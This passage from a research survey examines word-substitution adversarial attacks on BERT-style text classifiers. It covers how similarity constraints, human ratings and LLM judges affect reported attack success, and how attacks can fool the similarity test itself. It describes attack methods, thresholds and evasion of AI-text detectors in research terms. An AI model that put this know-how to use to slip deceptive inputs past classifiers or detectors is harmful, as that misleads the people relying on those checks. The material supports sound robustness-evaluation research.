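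TextFooler's sentence limit has a smaller effect. When Jin and colleagues removed it, BERT's accuracy on altered one-sentence film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, and on full-length reviews from 13.6% to 11.2%. The attack's success rate rose by about six points on the short reviews and about three on the long ones. The limit removes some bad candidates. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "diction" without the limit and with "affective" when the limit was in place. But most of the texts that fooled BERT did so with the limit in place.

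### The same constraints for different search methods

TextFooler owes its reputation partly to a comparison with the older genetic attack. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of full-length film reviews and changed 5.1% of the words, while the genetic attack succeeded on 97.0% and changed 14.7%. On pairs of sentences from a textual-entailment collection, the success rates were 95.8% for TextFooler and 70.0% for the genetic attack. Neither comparison used BERT as the target. These results don't by themselves show that TextFooler's search was better, because its constraints were also different. It accepted word vectors with a cosine of 0.5, where the genetic attack required 0.75, and it considered 50 candidates for each word instead of 8.

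Morris and colleagues separated the two explanations by running both searches under the same constraints, first TextFooler's and then TFAdjusted's. Both searches attacked BERT on one-sentence film reviews.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Average queries to BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
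| TFAdjusted's | TextFooler's | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did slightly better than TextFooler's under both sets of constraints, reversing the published ranking. Morris and colleagues attribute TextFooler's earlier lead to its more lenient constraints. Its word-vector limit was more lenient, but it also had a sentence-level test that the genetic attack lacked. Their experiment used different texts and a different target, so it doesn't show that the ranking would reverse on the long reviews and sentence pairs in the original comparison. TextFooler's search also needed far fewer queries, about 1/40 as many under its own constraints and about 1/160 under the strict ones, which matters to an attacker who pays for each query or could get caught making thousands of them.

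The constraints affected the success rate far more than the search method did. Switching from TextFooler's search to the genetic one raised the success rate by 3.9 points under the lenient constraints and 1.4 under the strict ones. Switching from lenient to strict constraints lowered it by about 80 points with either search. A small difference in thresholds could therefore easily hide the difference between the searches.

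A difference in software could also affect the success rate. Jin and colleagues reported accuracy of 86.0% before the attack and 11.5% after it, which implies a success rate of 86.6%. TextAttack's version of TextFooler reached 91.1% on the same kind of reviews. This gap of 4.5 points is slightly larger than the gap between the two searches, though some of it may be due to the two results coming from separately trained copies of BERT.

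Results on Yelp reviews vary even more. Jin and colleagues' figures imply a success rate of 93.2% for TextFooler against BERT, and Hauser and colleagues found 90.5% on reviews of fewer than 80 words. Yoo and Qi, who also used TextAttack, found 55.9%. Their limit of 5,000 queries per attack probably explains little of the difference, since Jin and colleagues' attacks needed only 827 on average. Yoo and Qi also trained their BERT on a sample of 30,000 reviews. Whatever the cause, using one paper's success rate as the baseline in another could create or erase a lead of about 37 percentage points.

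The number of candidates has a similar effect. Zhan and colleagues varied only how many replacement words an attack considered at each step, using the news reports and BERT. Going from 10 candidates to 50 raised the success rate by 19% and the number of queries by 121%. They point out that a later version of the genetic attack, presented as an improvement, changed the search method and also increased the candidates from 8 to 50. Its higher success rate is therefore weak evidence that the new search is better.

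### Where the numbers come from

Zhan and colleagues complain that papers often adopt a set of constraints without justifying it, and ask, for example, why a similarity threshold should be 0.85. Jin and colleagues do give a reason for their word-vector limit, writing that 50 candidates and a limit of 0.7 balanced variety and similarity in their experiments. But the released code used 0.5, so the limit they justified is not the one in the code.

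Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose TFAdjusted's limits of 0.9 for word vectors and 0.98 for sentences, so those limits reflect readers' judgements only for the encoder they tested. Yoo and Qi cite those recommendations as the basis for A2T's limits, but they set the word-vector limit at 0.8 and the sentence limit at 0.9. They also used a different encoder, DistilBERT, because USE can take up 9 gigabytes of a graphics card's memory and DistilBERT needs about a tenth as much. Saving memory is a good reason to choose an encoder, particularly if the card also has to train a model, but it is no evidence that 0.9 on DistilBERT preserves meaning as well as 0.98 did on the encoder tested with human ratings.

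Recent papers use a wider range of measures. The meaning of the limits in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* still depends on how TextAttack computes them. *From Insight to Exploit* uses ratings from a language model, which can't be converted into an angle, so finding out whether a minimum of 7 out of 10 is stricter than TextFooler's 0.878 requires trying both on the same texts. The ratings could also change if the researchers reword the instructions or switch to another model.

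Some papers report similarity without using it as a constraint. *Beyond Global Scalars* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for programs that detect AI-written text. It pairs each of 16,000 human texts with a version that a large language model rewrote using one of 36 methods, several of them meant to evade detection. In a check of 2,000 pairs, BERTScore similarity ranged from 0.751 to 0.982, and GPT-4o's ratings of how well the meaning survived ranged from 4.0 to 4.9 out of 5. The paper gives no minimum for either score.

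Papers on disguising AI-written text need a similarity threshold less than papers on word-swap attacks do. A rewritten text is still the work of an AI model even if its meaning changes, so its correct label stays the same. Similarity still matters because someone who disguises an essay presumably wants it to make the same points. But BERTScore values from 0.751 to 0.982 are hard to interpret without knowing what scores rewrites typically get when they change the meaning.

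Li and colleagues also had three people read 300 of the pairs, and reported that at least 92% of the rewrites were fluent and "topically faithful". This is a looser standard than keeping the meaning, because a rewrite that changes "profits rose" to "profits fell" is still fluent and on the same topic.

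## What people say about texts that passed the tests

Several groups of researchers have asked people about TextFooler's altered texts, with very different results. In one study, the texts scored 0.91 out of 1 for similarity to the originals. In another, the researchers estimated that only about 4% of the texts were valid. The results differ mainly because the researchers asked different questions. Some asked whether two texts were similar, while others asked whether the meaning was the same, whether one new word was acceptable, or which label a text should get.

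### Two judges and the word "similar"

The 0.91 comes from Jin and colleagues, who developed TextFooler. They tested 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered sentence pairs from a textual-entailment collection. Two university-educated native English speakers judged each set after passing a trial batch. They rated each altered text as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The ratings averaged 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the sentence pairs. These averages don't show how many texts failed, because 0.91 could mean 91 similar texts and 9 dissimilar ones, or 82 similar texts and 18 ambiguous ones.

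The judges also labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered texts. The labels for the two versions agreed for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. Lower agreement on the sentence pairs is to be expected, because in textual entailment a small change of meaning can change the label. Jin and colleagues give the example that if a kid in a red hat is running, it follows that "a kid is running" but not that "a girl is running", although most people would call those two sentences similar.

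Small panels of human evaluators were normal in this field. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists the human evaluations in 15 papers that introduced attacks. Eight of the papers used two to six people, and three used none. The largest panel, for TextBugger, had 297 people.

### Asking whether the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues thought that asking whether texts were "similar" made the attacks look better than they were, so they asked about meaning instead. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them the original and altered texts side by side with the differences highlighted. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each pair, and the study used 100 successful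 attacks for each combination of attack method and type of text.

When people rated how well the altered texts kept their meaning, TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of Alzantot's genetic attack averaged 2.70. Both averages are well below 4 ("agree"), the minimum Morris and colleagues propose for a text that keeps its meaning. TextFooler scored lowest on Yelp reviews, at 3.05, and slightly higher on film reviews, at 3.37 for one-sentence reviews and 3.41 for full-length ones.

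The workers often disagreed. The most popular answer for a text got an average of 5.09 of the 10 votes, compared with about 3.8 if the workers had chosen at random among the five options. An average rating near 3 can therefore result from a split between workers who think the meaning survived and workers who think it didn't.

### One swap at a time

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues asked workers about single word swaps because they suspected that people who compare two long texts don't bother with the details. For each of four attacks, they showed workers 100 swaps as bare pairs of words and another 100 inside an 11-word stretch of text. The workers rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning. In a trial run, many workers agreed that "bad" could replace "good", so the researchers added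 a warning that it isn't enough for both words to fit the same sentence.

| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Share rated above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

A rating of 5 means "somewhat agree". PWWS's ratings drop the most when people see the context, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that most of its synonyms belong to the wrong sense of the word. Of the four attacks, BAE has the strictest sentence-encoder limit and the lowest ratings.

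Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues had to get from single swaps to whole texts. They count an attack as valid only if all its swaps are valid, and estimate the share of valid attacks as

P(valid) ≈ p(1)·q + p(2)·q² + p(3)·q³ + …

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of swaps that people accept. For TextFooler, q is 0.24. An attack with one swap then has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two swaps 5.8%, and one with three 1.4%. With nine swaps, about the average for a news report, the chance is roughly three in a million.

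Adding up the terms gives about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The paper's headline figure, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning, is based on these totals. The figure is an estimate because nobody in the study judged a whole text.

Texts with three or more swaps can add at most 1.4 points to TextFooler's 4%, so most of that 4% must come from texts with one or two swaps. Such texts are fairly rare, making up only 26% of the altered Yelp reviews and 11% of the altered news reports when Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training data.

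### Are the swaps independent?

Multiplying the chances is correct only if the swaps in a text are independent. Acceptable swaps may instead cluster, because some texts contain many words with close synonyms and others contain many names and technical terms. Suppose that each swap has a 40% chance of being acceptable in half the texts and an 8% chance in the other half. The average is still 24%, but 3.2% of the texts with three swaps are valid, more than twice the 1.4% from the formula. In the extreme case, the swaps in each text are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, and 24% of the texts are valid.

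Hauser and colleagues accept that the assumption is false, but argue that it probably makes their estimate too high. One reason is that every attack except PWWS favours similarity when it chooses the last swap, so that swap tends to be milder than the rest. Uneven chances do lower the product. Chances of 12%, 12% and 48% average 24%, but their product is 0.7%, compared with 1.4% for three chances of 24%. The argument doesn't work for texts with a single swap, because that swap is also the last one and should have a better chance than 24%. Texts with one or two swaps account for most of the 4%.

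Their other reason is that people may reject several changes together even if they would accept each one alone. Dyrmishi and colleagues found some support for this, since their participants thought an attack preserved less of the meaning when it changed more words. But the number of changed words didn't affect whether people gave the text its original label. Multiplying the chances is therefore a more reasonable model for meaning than for labels.

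The estimate also comes from only 100 swaps. The true share of acceptable swaps could easily be anywhere from 16% to 33%, which would put the chance that all three swaps in a text are acceptable between 0.4% and 3.6%. The 96% is therefore rough. But even if acceptable swaps always occur together in the same texts, 76% of TextFooler's texts with three swaps are invalid by this definition.

### Label, meaning and suspicion

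Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies, testing nine attacks by surveying 378 people about more than 3,000 texts. The texts were film or business reviews of up to 50 words. Each person first saw five altered texts and five unrelated originals in shuffled order, labeled each as positive or negative, and guessed whether a computer had altered it. Later they compared altered texts with their originals and rated whether the altered versions kept the meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

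People gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts. They gave the correct label to only 88.78% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks aren't responsible for all of the 28% of altered texts that they labeled differently. The gap between the two figures implies that the attacks spoiled about 22% of the texts if a spoiled text clearly expresses the opposite verdict, or about 44% if it is so confusing that people guess.

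The results for five of the nine attacks show how far the label, the meaning and the appearance of a text can come apart:

| Texts | Given the original label | Meaning kept (1 to 4) | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuleshov's attack | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
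| Unaltered originals | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

TextFooler's label result does not differ significantly from that of unaltered texts, but its average rating for meaning is only 2.47, about halfway between "somehow" and "almost". Kuleshov's attack and PWWS have the same rating for meaning but are 12 points apart on the label. A review can lose many details and still be recognizably favourable, so someone who cares only about the label can defend TextFooler much more easily than someone who promised to keep the meaning.

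BAE's results were nearly the opposite. People labelled its texts only slightly more accurately than by guessing, but suspected them less often than texts from any other attack in the table. BAE takes its words from BERT's predictions of what would fit the sentence, so the result may read naturally but express a different opinion.

Across all nine attacks, people judged 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals to be computer-altered. Morris and colleagues had asked their workers much the same question, and the workers judged 57% of TextFooler's altered film reviews and 19% of the originals to be computer-altered. The figures are close, perhaps because "real or computer-altered" leaves less room for interpretation than "similar".

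Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately showed people equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of the words changed. An attack's ordinary output may have a different mix, so the average over all the texts may not represent it.

Some of their results on grammar are also puzzling. People were more suspicious of texts in which they apparently saw no grammatical errors (73.0%) than of texts in which they saw some (44.6%), and they apparently saw fewer errors when more words had changed. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" should mean there were no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, that would explain both results. When people compared altered texts with the originals, they were asked a clearer question, whether the attack had introduced errors. They said it had in 40.6% of the altered texts, while LanguageTool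 found errors in only 17.7%.

### The same attack in five studies

The table compares the results for TextFooler. In the row for Herel and colleagues, which covers their runs with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a text counts as accepted if its average rating was at least 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Study | What people saw | What they judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Both whole texts | Similarity, in three steps | 0.91 and 0.86 out of 1 |
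| Morris and colleagues | Both whole texts, changes highlighted | Meaning kept, 1 to 5 | Average of 3.28 |
| Herel and colleagues | Both whole texts | Similar meaning, 1 to 4 | 8% to 43% accepted |
| Hauser and colleagues | 11 words around one swap | Meaning kept, 1 to 7 | 24% of swaps above 5 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | The altered text alone | Positive or negative | 85.9% given the original label |
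| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Both whole texts | Meaning kept, 1 to 4 | Average of 2.47 |

Four of these studies report averages, which we can roughly compare by rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. Jin's reviews score 0.91, Morris's texts 0.57, Dyrmishi's 0.49 and Hauser's single swaps 0.41. The big drop comes with the change from rating similarity to rating meaning. The choice between an average and a pass mark also affects how a result sounds. Hauser's average of 3.47 out of 7 sounds middling, but the same ratings sound like a failure when reported as "24% above 5".

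The choice of raters seems to matter less. Dyrmishi and colleagues included both native speakers and people with a limited working knowledge of English. They found no effect of proficiency on the labels, although native speakers gave lower ratings for meaning than the least proficient group. Their participants' ratings for meaning also put the four attacks that Hauser tested in the same order as the ratings from Hauser's workers, with TextFooler first and BAE last.

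### Setting the thresholds from ratings

The tests may be fine and the thresholds too low. If so, researchers should collect ratings and raise each threshold until people accept the texts that pass. Morris and colleagues did this when they built TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler.

The researchers first showed workers pairs of words and had them rate whether replacing the first word with the second would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They grouped the pairs by cosine similarity, in steps of 0.02, and used each group's average rating to choose a minimum similarity of 0.9. With that limit, they ran the attack at five sentence-encoder thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 altered texts per threshold. At 0.98, the workers on average agreed that the altered texts kept their meaning.

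The table shows how the ratings and the success rate against BERT changed. The last three rows are from an ablation in which Morris and colleagues reran TFAdjusted with one test removed at a time.

| | Full-length film reviews (IMDB) | Yelp reviews | One-sentence film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning kept, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
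| Success, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Success without the word-vector test | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Success without the sentence-encoder test | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Success without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

Ratings rose to about 4, and the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on every type of text. TFAdjusted's changes were also harder to spot. Workers asked to tell altered film reviews from real ones were right 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for those altered by TextFooler.

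The word-vector test accounts for most of the blocked attacks. Without it, the attack succeeds on 87.1% of the full-length film reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, even with the 0.98 sentence limit in place. So for long texts, a sentence limit that looks extremely strict restricts the attack very little on its own. The simplified encoder that only adds up word vectors shows how this can happen, since at 0.98 it lets an attack replace four words of a 215-word review with unrelated ones.

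Morris and colleagues chose the threshold to bring the average rating up to 4, so the rise in the ratings is less informative than it looks. The reviews rated before and after also differ, because TFAdjusted succeeds on only about one short review in ten, and those may be the reviews where a small change is enough to fool BERT. The standard seems to carry over to another search method, since the genetic search averaged 4.11 under the same constraints.

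### What a strict cut-off throws away

Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is fairly robust to synonym swaps that keep the meaning. The low attack success rate supports this only if the strict tests reject few valid swaps, and Hauser and colleagues object that the tests reject many. In their ratings, swaps with higher word-vector or sentence-encoder scores were more likely to be acceptable, but people also accepted swaps that scored well below Morris's limits. A cut-off set where the average rating reaches "agree" discards all of those swaps.

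Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attacks, which show that stricter settings block both bad changes and acceptable ones. Without the stricter settings, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a description of a film. The stricter settings rightly prevented this, but they also prevented a change from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept.

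Hauser and colleagues instead suggest comparing each new text with the original rather than with the previous version. With TextFooler's thresholds unchanged, this cut its success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on news reports and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews. Raising the thresholds to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences lowered the rates further, to 7.5% and 11.1%. These thresholds are looser than Morris's, though the sentence scores come from a different encoder.

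Herel and colleagues blame the encoder for the bad texts that pass. If a similarity measure places texts with opposite meanings close together, raising the threshold removes good texts along with bad ones, so they built a new encoder instead.

### Why an average of 4 doesn't clear each text

An average rating can hide failed texts. TFAdjusted's average for full-length film reviews was 4.06. People would produce the same average if they gave 80 altered texts an average of 4.5 and another 20 an average of 2.3, and a fifth of the texts would have failed. If every text got either a 5 or a 1, about 23% of them could get a 1 and the average would still be 4.06. TFAdjusted's ratings are unlikely to be so extreme, but the average doesn't rule it out, and Chiang and Lee found ungrammatical word endings among its outputs.

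The word limit has the same weakness. Its 0.9 threshold is based on average ratings for groups of word pairs, and the workers rated what a swap does "in general", while an attack makes the swap in one particular sentence.

Newer work also judges individual texts by their group's average. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had people and a language model, Llama 3.3, rewrite true and false stories to mislead a lie detector. To check that the rewrites kept the original meaning, 349 other people rated whether each version followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. The human rewrites scored worse than the originals as a group, so the researchers dropped the 70 with the lowest ratings. Llama's rewrites did not score worse as a group, so the researchers kept them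 all, including any that had scored badly. Comparing a rewrite with the summary also can't reveal a change to a detail that the summary leaves out.

A stricter rule would reject each text whose own ratings are too low. But an attack may try thousands of altered texts, and paying ten people to read each one would cost too much, so some researchers use language models as judges instead.

### Language models as judges

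In *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 pairs of original and altered texts with the changes marked. GPT-4 rated how well each altered text kept the original meaning, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical). Five of the paper's authors rated texts under the same instructions. Zhou and colleagues then recalculated the attacks' success rates, counting only the texts that each kind of judge accepted.

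| Attack | Success rate | After filtering by people | After filtering by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| Later version of the genetic attack | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |

The last two columns are never more than seven points apart, so GPT-4 can estimate well how much of an attack's success is real. Its ratings of single texts are less certain. GPT-4 and the human raters gave exactly the same score 72% of the time and were within one point of each other 99% of the time. The 99% is weak evidence of agreement, since two people choosing at random on a five-point scale would be within one point 52% of the time. It also counts a 2 and a 3 as agreement, even if the pass mark is 3.

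PWWS now comes out ahead of TextFooler, unlike in the earlier studies. BAE's success rate before filtering is also far from the 14% that Hauser and colleagues measured on news reports, so the set-ups must have differed in some important way.

GPT-4 was too slow and expensive to run at every step of an attack, so Zhou and colleagues used about 12,000 of its ratings to train TinyLlama, a small open model, and used TinyLlama's score as a constraint. They compared this constraint with ordinary similarity thresholds on one-sentence film reviews, averaging the results over four attacks.

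| Constraint | Success rate | Successes that GPT-4 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack's own settings | 86.2% | 25.6% |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, at least 0.90 | 25.6% | 12.9% |
| Universal Sentence Encoder, at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| BERTScore, at least 0.95 | 22.9% | 9.1% |
| TinyLlama rating, at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| TinyLlama rating, at least 4 | 24.5% | 19.8% |

This table quantifies Hauser's objection. Raising the encoder threshold to 0.90 removes most of the bad texts, but it also halves the number of attacks that GPT-4 accepts, and 0.95 removes nearly all of them. Using TinyLlama with a pass mark of 3 instead increases the number of accepted attacks, because when a bad swap is blocked, the attack looks for a better one. Each successful attack then takes about 34 seconds, compared with 3 under the attacks' own settings.

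The comparison favours TinyLlama, because it was trained on GPT-4's ratings and GPT-4 also judged the results. Even so, GPT-4 rejected 28% of the texts that passed at a threshold of 3. TinyLlama matched the human raters exactly 86% of the time and GPT-4 only 72%, which is odd given that TinyLlama learned from GPT-4's ratings.

More recent work measures agreement more carefully. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to judge whether two versions of a text are equivalent, and compares its judgments with those of two people on 150 examples. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. By this measure, Gemini is as good a judge as a second person would be. Its kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other,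 and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.634.

This also shows how hard the question is for people. If half the examples were equivalent, a kappa of 0.634 would mean the two people disagreed on 18% of all the examples. They agreed more often on whether a model's answer contained a hallucination (an invented statement), with a kappa of 0.792.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test that goes beyond simple accuracy or correlation to decide when a language model may replace human annotators. A model that agrees with humans on ordinary texts may not agree with them on attacked ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that when single language-model judges rated the harmfulness of a model's outputs under attack, their ratings were noisy and had no consistent relationship with human ratings.

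### BeamAttack: high scores and 7% valid

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that did very well on automatic measures but very badly with human judges. BeamAttack works on several partly altered texts at once and keeps altering the most promising ones. At each step it can delete a word, leave it alone or replace it with one that a language model predicts for the gap. If several texts fool the classifier, it picks the one with the highest score from BLEURT, a neural network that rates how similar two texts are in meaning.

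BeamAttack succeeded almost every time on fact-checking texts against a classifier already trained to resist attacks. Its average BLEURT score was 0.84 out of 1, the highest of the four attacks compared, and its average character similarity was 0.97.

Fazla and colleagues had entered the attack in a 2024 competition, where human judges also rated a sample of the altered texts. They found that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense, the worst result in that round. The whole sample came from the fact-checking task, and 96% of it targeted the attack-resistant classifier, so results may be better for other texts and easier targets. But the BLEURT score of 0.84 also came from these conditions.

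Fazla and colleagues attribute the changed meanings to the language model, which suggests words that fit the sentence but may well mean the opposite of the original word. They suspect the deletions caused much of the nonsense. The BLEURT score is high partly because BeamAttack uses BLEURT to choose its final text and the evaluation then uses BLEURT again. The character score mainly shows that most of the text stayed the same, but one word can determine whether a factual claim is true.

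## When the attack fools the test and the classifier is right

A fact-checking program should change its answer when a claim changes from true to false. If an attack makes that change and its similarity test wrongly accepts the new text, the evaluation counts the attack as a success and the program's correct new answer as an error.

Morris gives an example from textual entailment. The first sentence is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and the second, "Two men are sitting down", follows from it. A classifier labels the pair correctly with 99.8% confidence. The attack then changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly labels the new pair a contradiction, with 99.9% confidence. But the Universal Sentence Encoder gives the altered text a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the original, above TextFooler's threshold of 0.878, so an attack with that threshold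 would count the new label as the classifier's mistake.

Morris calls an altered text like this a second-order adversarial example, because the test accepted it even though its meaning had changed. Attacks are supposed to find first-order adversarial examples, in which the test correctly accepts the text and the classifier wrongly changes its answer.

A text can be a second-order example whatever the classifier does. When Morris's attack changed a film that may "please those who love movies" into one that may "displease those who hate movies", and "young" fans into "old" ones, the encoder's score was 0.92 and BERT's label stayed negative. An ordinary attack would discard that text as a failure, although the encoder made the same kind of mistake as before. Four outcomes are possible for a text that passes the test:

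| | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept | The attack fails | First-order example, counted as a success |
| Meaning changed | Second-order example, but the attack fails | Second-order example, counted as a success |

In the bottom right cell, the classifier may still be wrong. Changing "two hours" to "three hours" in a rave review changes the meaning but not the correct label, so if the classifier switches to "negative", both the test and the classifier are wrong.

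### Why searching makes it worse

Suppose that a test wrongly accepts only 2% of the candidates that change a text's meaning. That sounds like a good test. But if an attack tries 200 such candidates, and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

TextFooler considers up to 50 candidates for each word, so it can reach 200 candidates after four words. The true chance would be lower if the errors cluster in certain texts, but still far above 2%.

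The attack also keeps only texts that change the classifier's answer, and a real change of meaning is a good way to do that. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that an attack goes through 10,000 candidates, half of which keep the meaning. The test accepts 4,500 of the faithful ones and 100 of the others, so only 2% of the accepted texts are bad. Now say that the classifier changes its answer, correctly, on 60 of the 100 bad texts. The share of bad texts among the attack's successes depends on how often the classifier stumbles over the faithful ones:

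| Faithful texts that change the answer | First-order successes | Second-order successes | Second-order share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 60 | 57% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 60 | 93% |
| None | 0 | 60 | 100% |

The better the classifier, the larger the share of successes that are the test's errors. Even a perfect classifier would have an attack success rate above zero. This may partly explain why judges found only 7% of BeamAttack's texts valid, since nearly all of them targeted a classifier that its developers had already trained to resist attacks. Training a classifier on an attack's successes with their original labels is also risky for this reason. Training on the example above would teach the classifier that "Two women are standing down" follows from a sentence about two men sitting.

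The words that attacks choose provide some evidence of this selection. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser and colleagues identified the label that each word was most typical of in the training texts. On news reports, 67% of the words that TextFooler replaced were most typical of the correct topic, compared with 25% of its replacements. But with four topics, about 25% of words chosen at random would also be most typical of the correct one. TextFooler's replacements were also rare, with a median of 18 appearances in the training texts, compared with 736 for the words they replaced. TextFooler may therefore succeed partly by using words that the classifier has had little training on, which would be a real weakness in the classifier.

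BERT-Attack, which has a very loose similarity limit, gives clearer evidence. Its replacements on Yelp reviews were common words, with a median of 3,398 appearances, but only 36% were most typical of the correct label. Random words would give about 50%, so the replacements lean towards the wrong label. Hauser and colleagues point out that it would be no surprise if such swaps fooled a classifier that only counted words.

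### Attacking the test directly

To find out how easily an attack can fool a similarity test, Morris wrote one attack on classifiers and another on the test itself:

| | Attack on the classifier | Attack on the similarity test |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement words | Synonyms from WordNet | Antonyms from WordNet |
| Goal | Change the classifier's answer | Change at least three words |
| Similarity to the original | At least ε | At least ε |
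| Search | Most important words first, keeping one text at a time | Beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at a time |

Both attacks used the GPT-2 limit of 2.0, and neither could change stopwords or change the same word twice. Morris ran them on 100 texts each from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for textual entailment, and from SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, two collections of film reviews. The attacks targeted nine classifiers, made by training BERT and two related models, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on each collection. The similarity test was either the Universal Sentence Encoder or BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word.

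Morris varied the threshold ε, mostly from 0.75 to 1, and plotted the results as a constraint robustness curve. Each point on the curve represents one threshold. The vertical axis shows the success rate of the attack on the classifier, and the horizontal axis shows the success rate of the attack on the test. Both rates rise as the threshold falls. With a good test, the curve climbs steeply at first, because many synonym swaps pass before many antonym swaps do.

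The area under the curve sums this up, but neither attack succeeds every time even without a threshold, so Morris divides the area by the product of the two highest success rates. In a made-up example, the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3, which gives

0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5

Morris calls the result the Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic, or ACCS. The best possible score is 1. Morris puts a naive constraint at 0, whereas guessing scores 0.5 on an ordinary ROC curve.

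| Collection | Classifier | Universal Sentence Encoder | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 0.730 | 0.590 |
| SNLI | ALBERT | 0.678 | 0.569 |
| SNLI | DistilBERT | 0.721 | 0.575 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 0.423 | 0.290 |
| SST-2 | ALBERT | 0.464 | 0.407 |
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 0.511 | 0.405 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.383 | 0.382 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | ALBERT | 0.427 | 0.388 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.466 | 0.448 |

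The Universal Sentence Encoder scored higher in all nine cases, though once by only 0.001. But BERTScore had done better in Morris's test on ready-made synonym and antonym swaps. Morris suggests that BERTScore is better at judging changes of one or two words and the encoder at judging larger ones. The choice of thresholds may also have mattered, because BERTScore's values tend to be lower. Morris estimates that 0.8 on the encoder's scale may correspond to about 0.5 on BERTScore's, so starting the thresholds at 0.75 on SNLI and Rotten Tomatoes could have left out much of BERTScore's useful range.

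### Are most successes first-order?

Morris concludes that the encoder is "effective" as a constraint and that BERTScore is "nearly ineffectual", although neither scored especially high. At any given threshold, the attack on the classifier succeeded more than twice as often as the attack on the test. Morris infers that most adversarial examples in published attacks may be first-order.

This argument has some merit. The attack on the test used a more thorough search and words chosen to damage the meaning, and it didn't have to change a classifier's answer. It still succeeded less often, so either the encoder or some other handicap must have hindered it.

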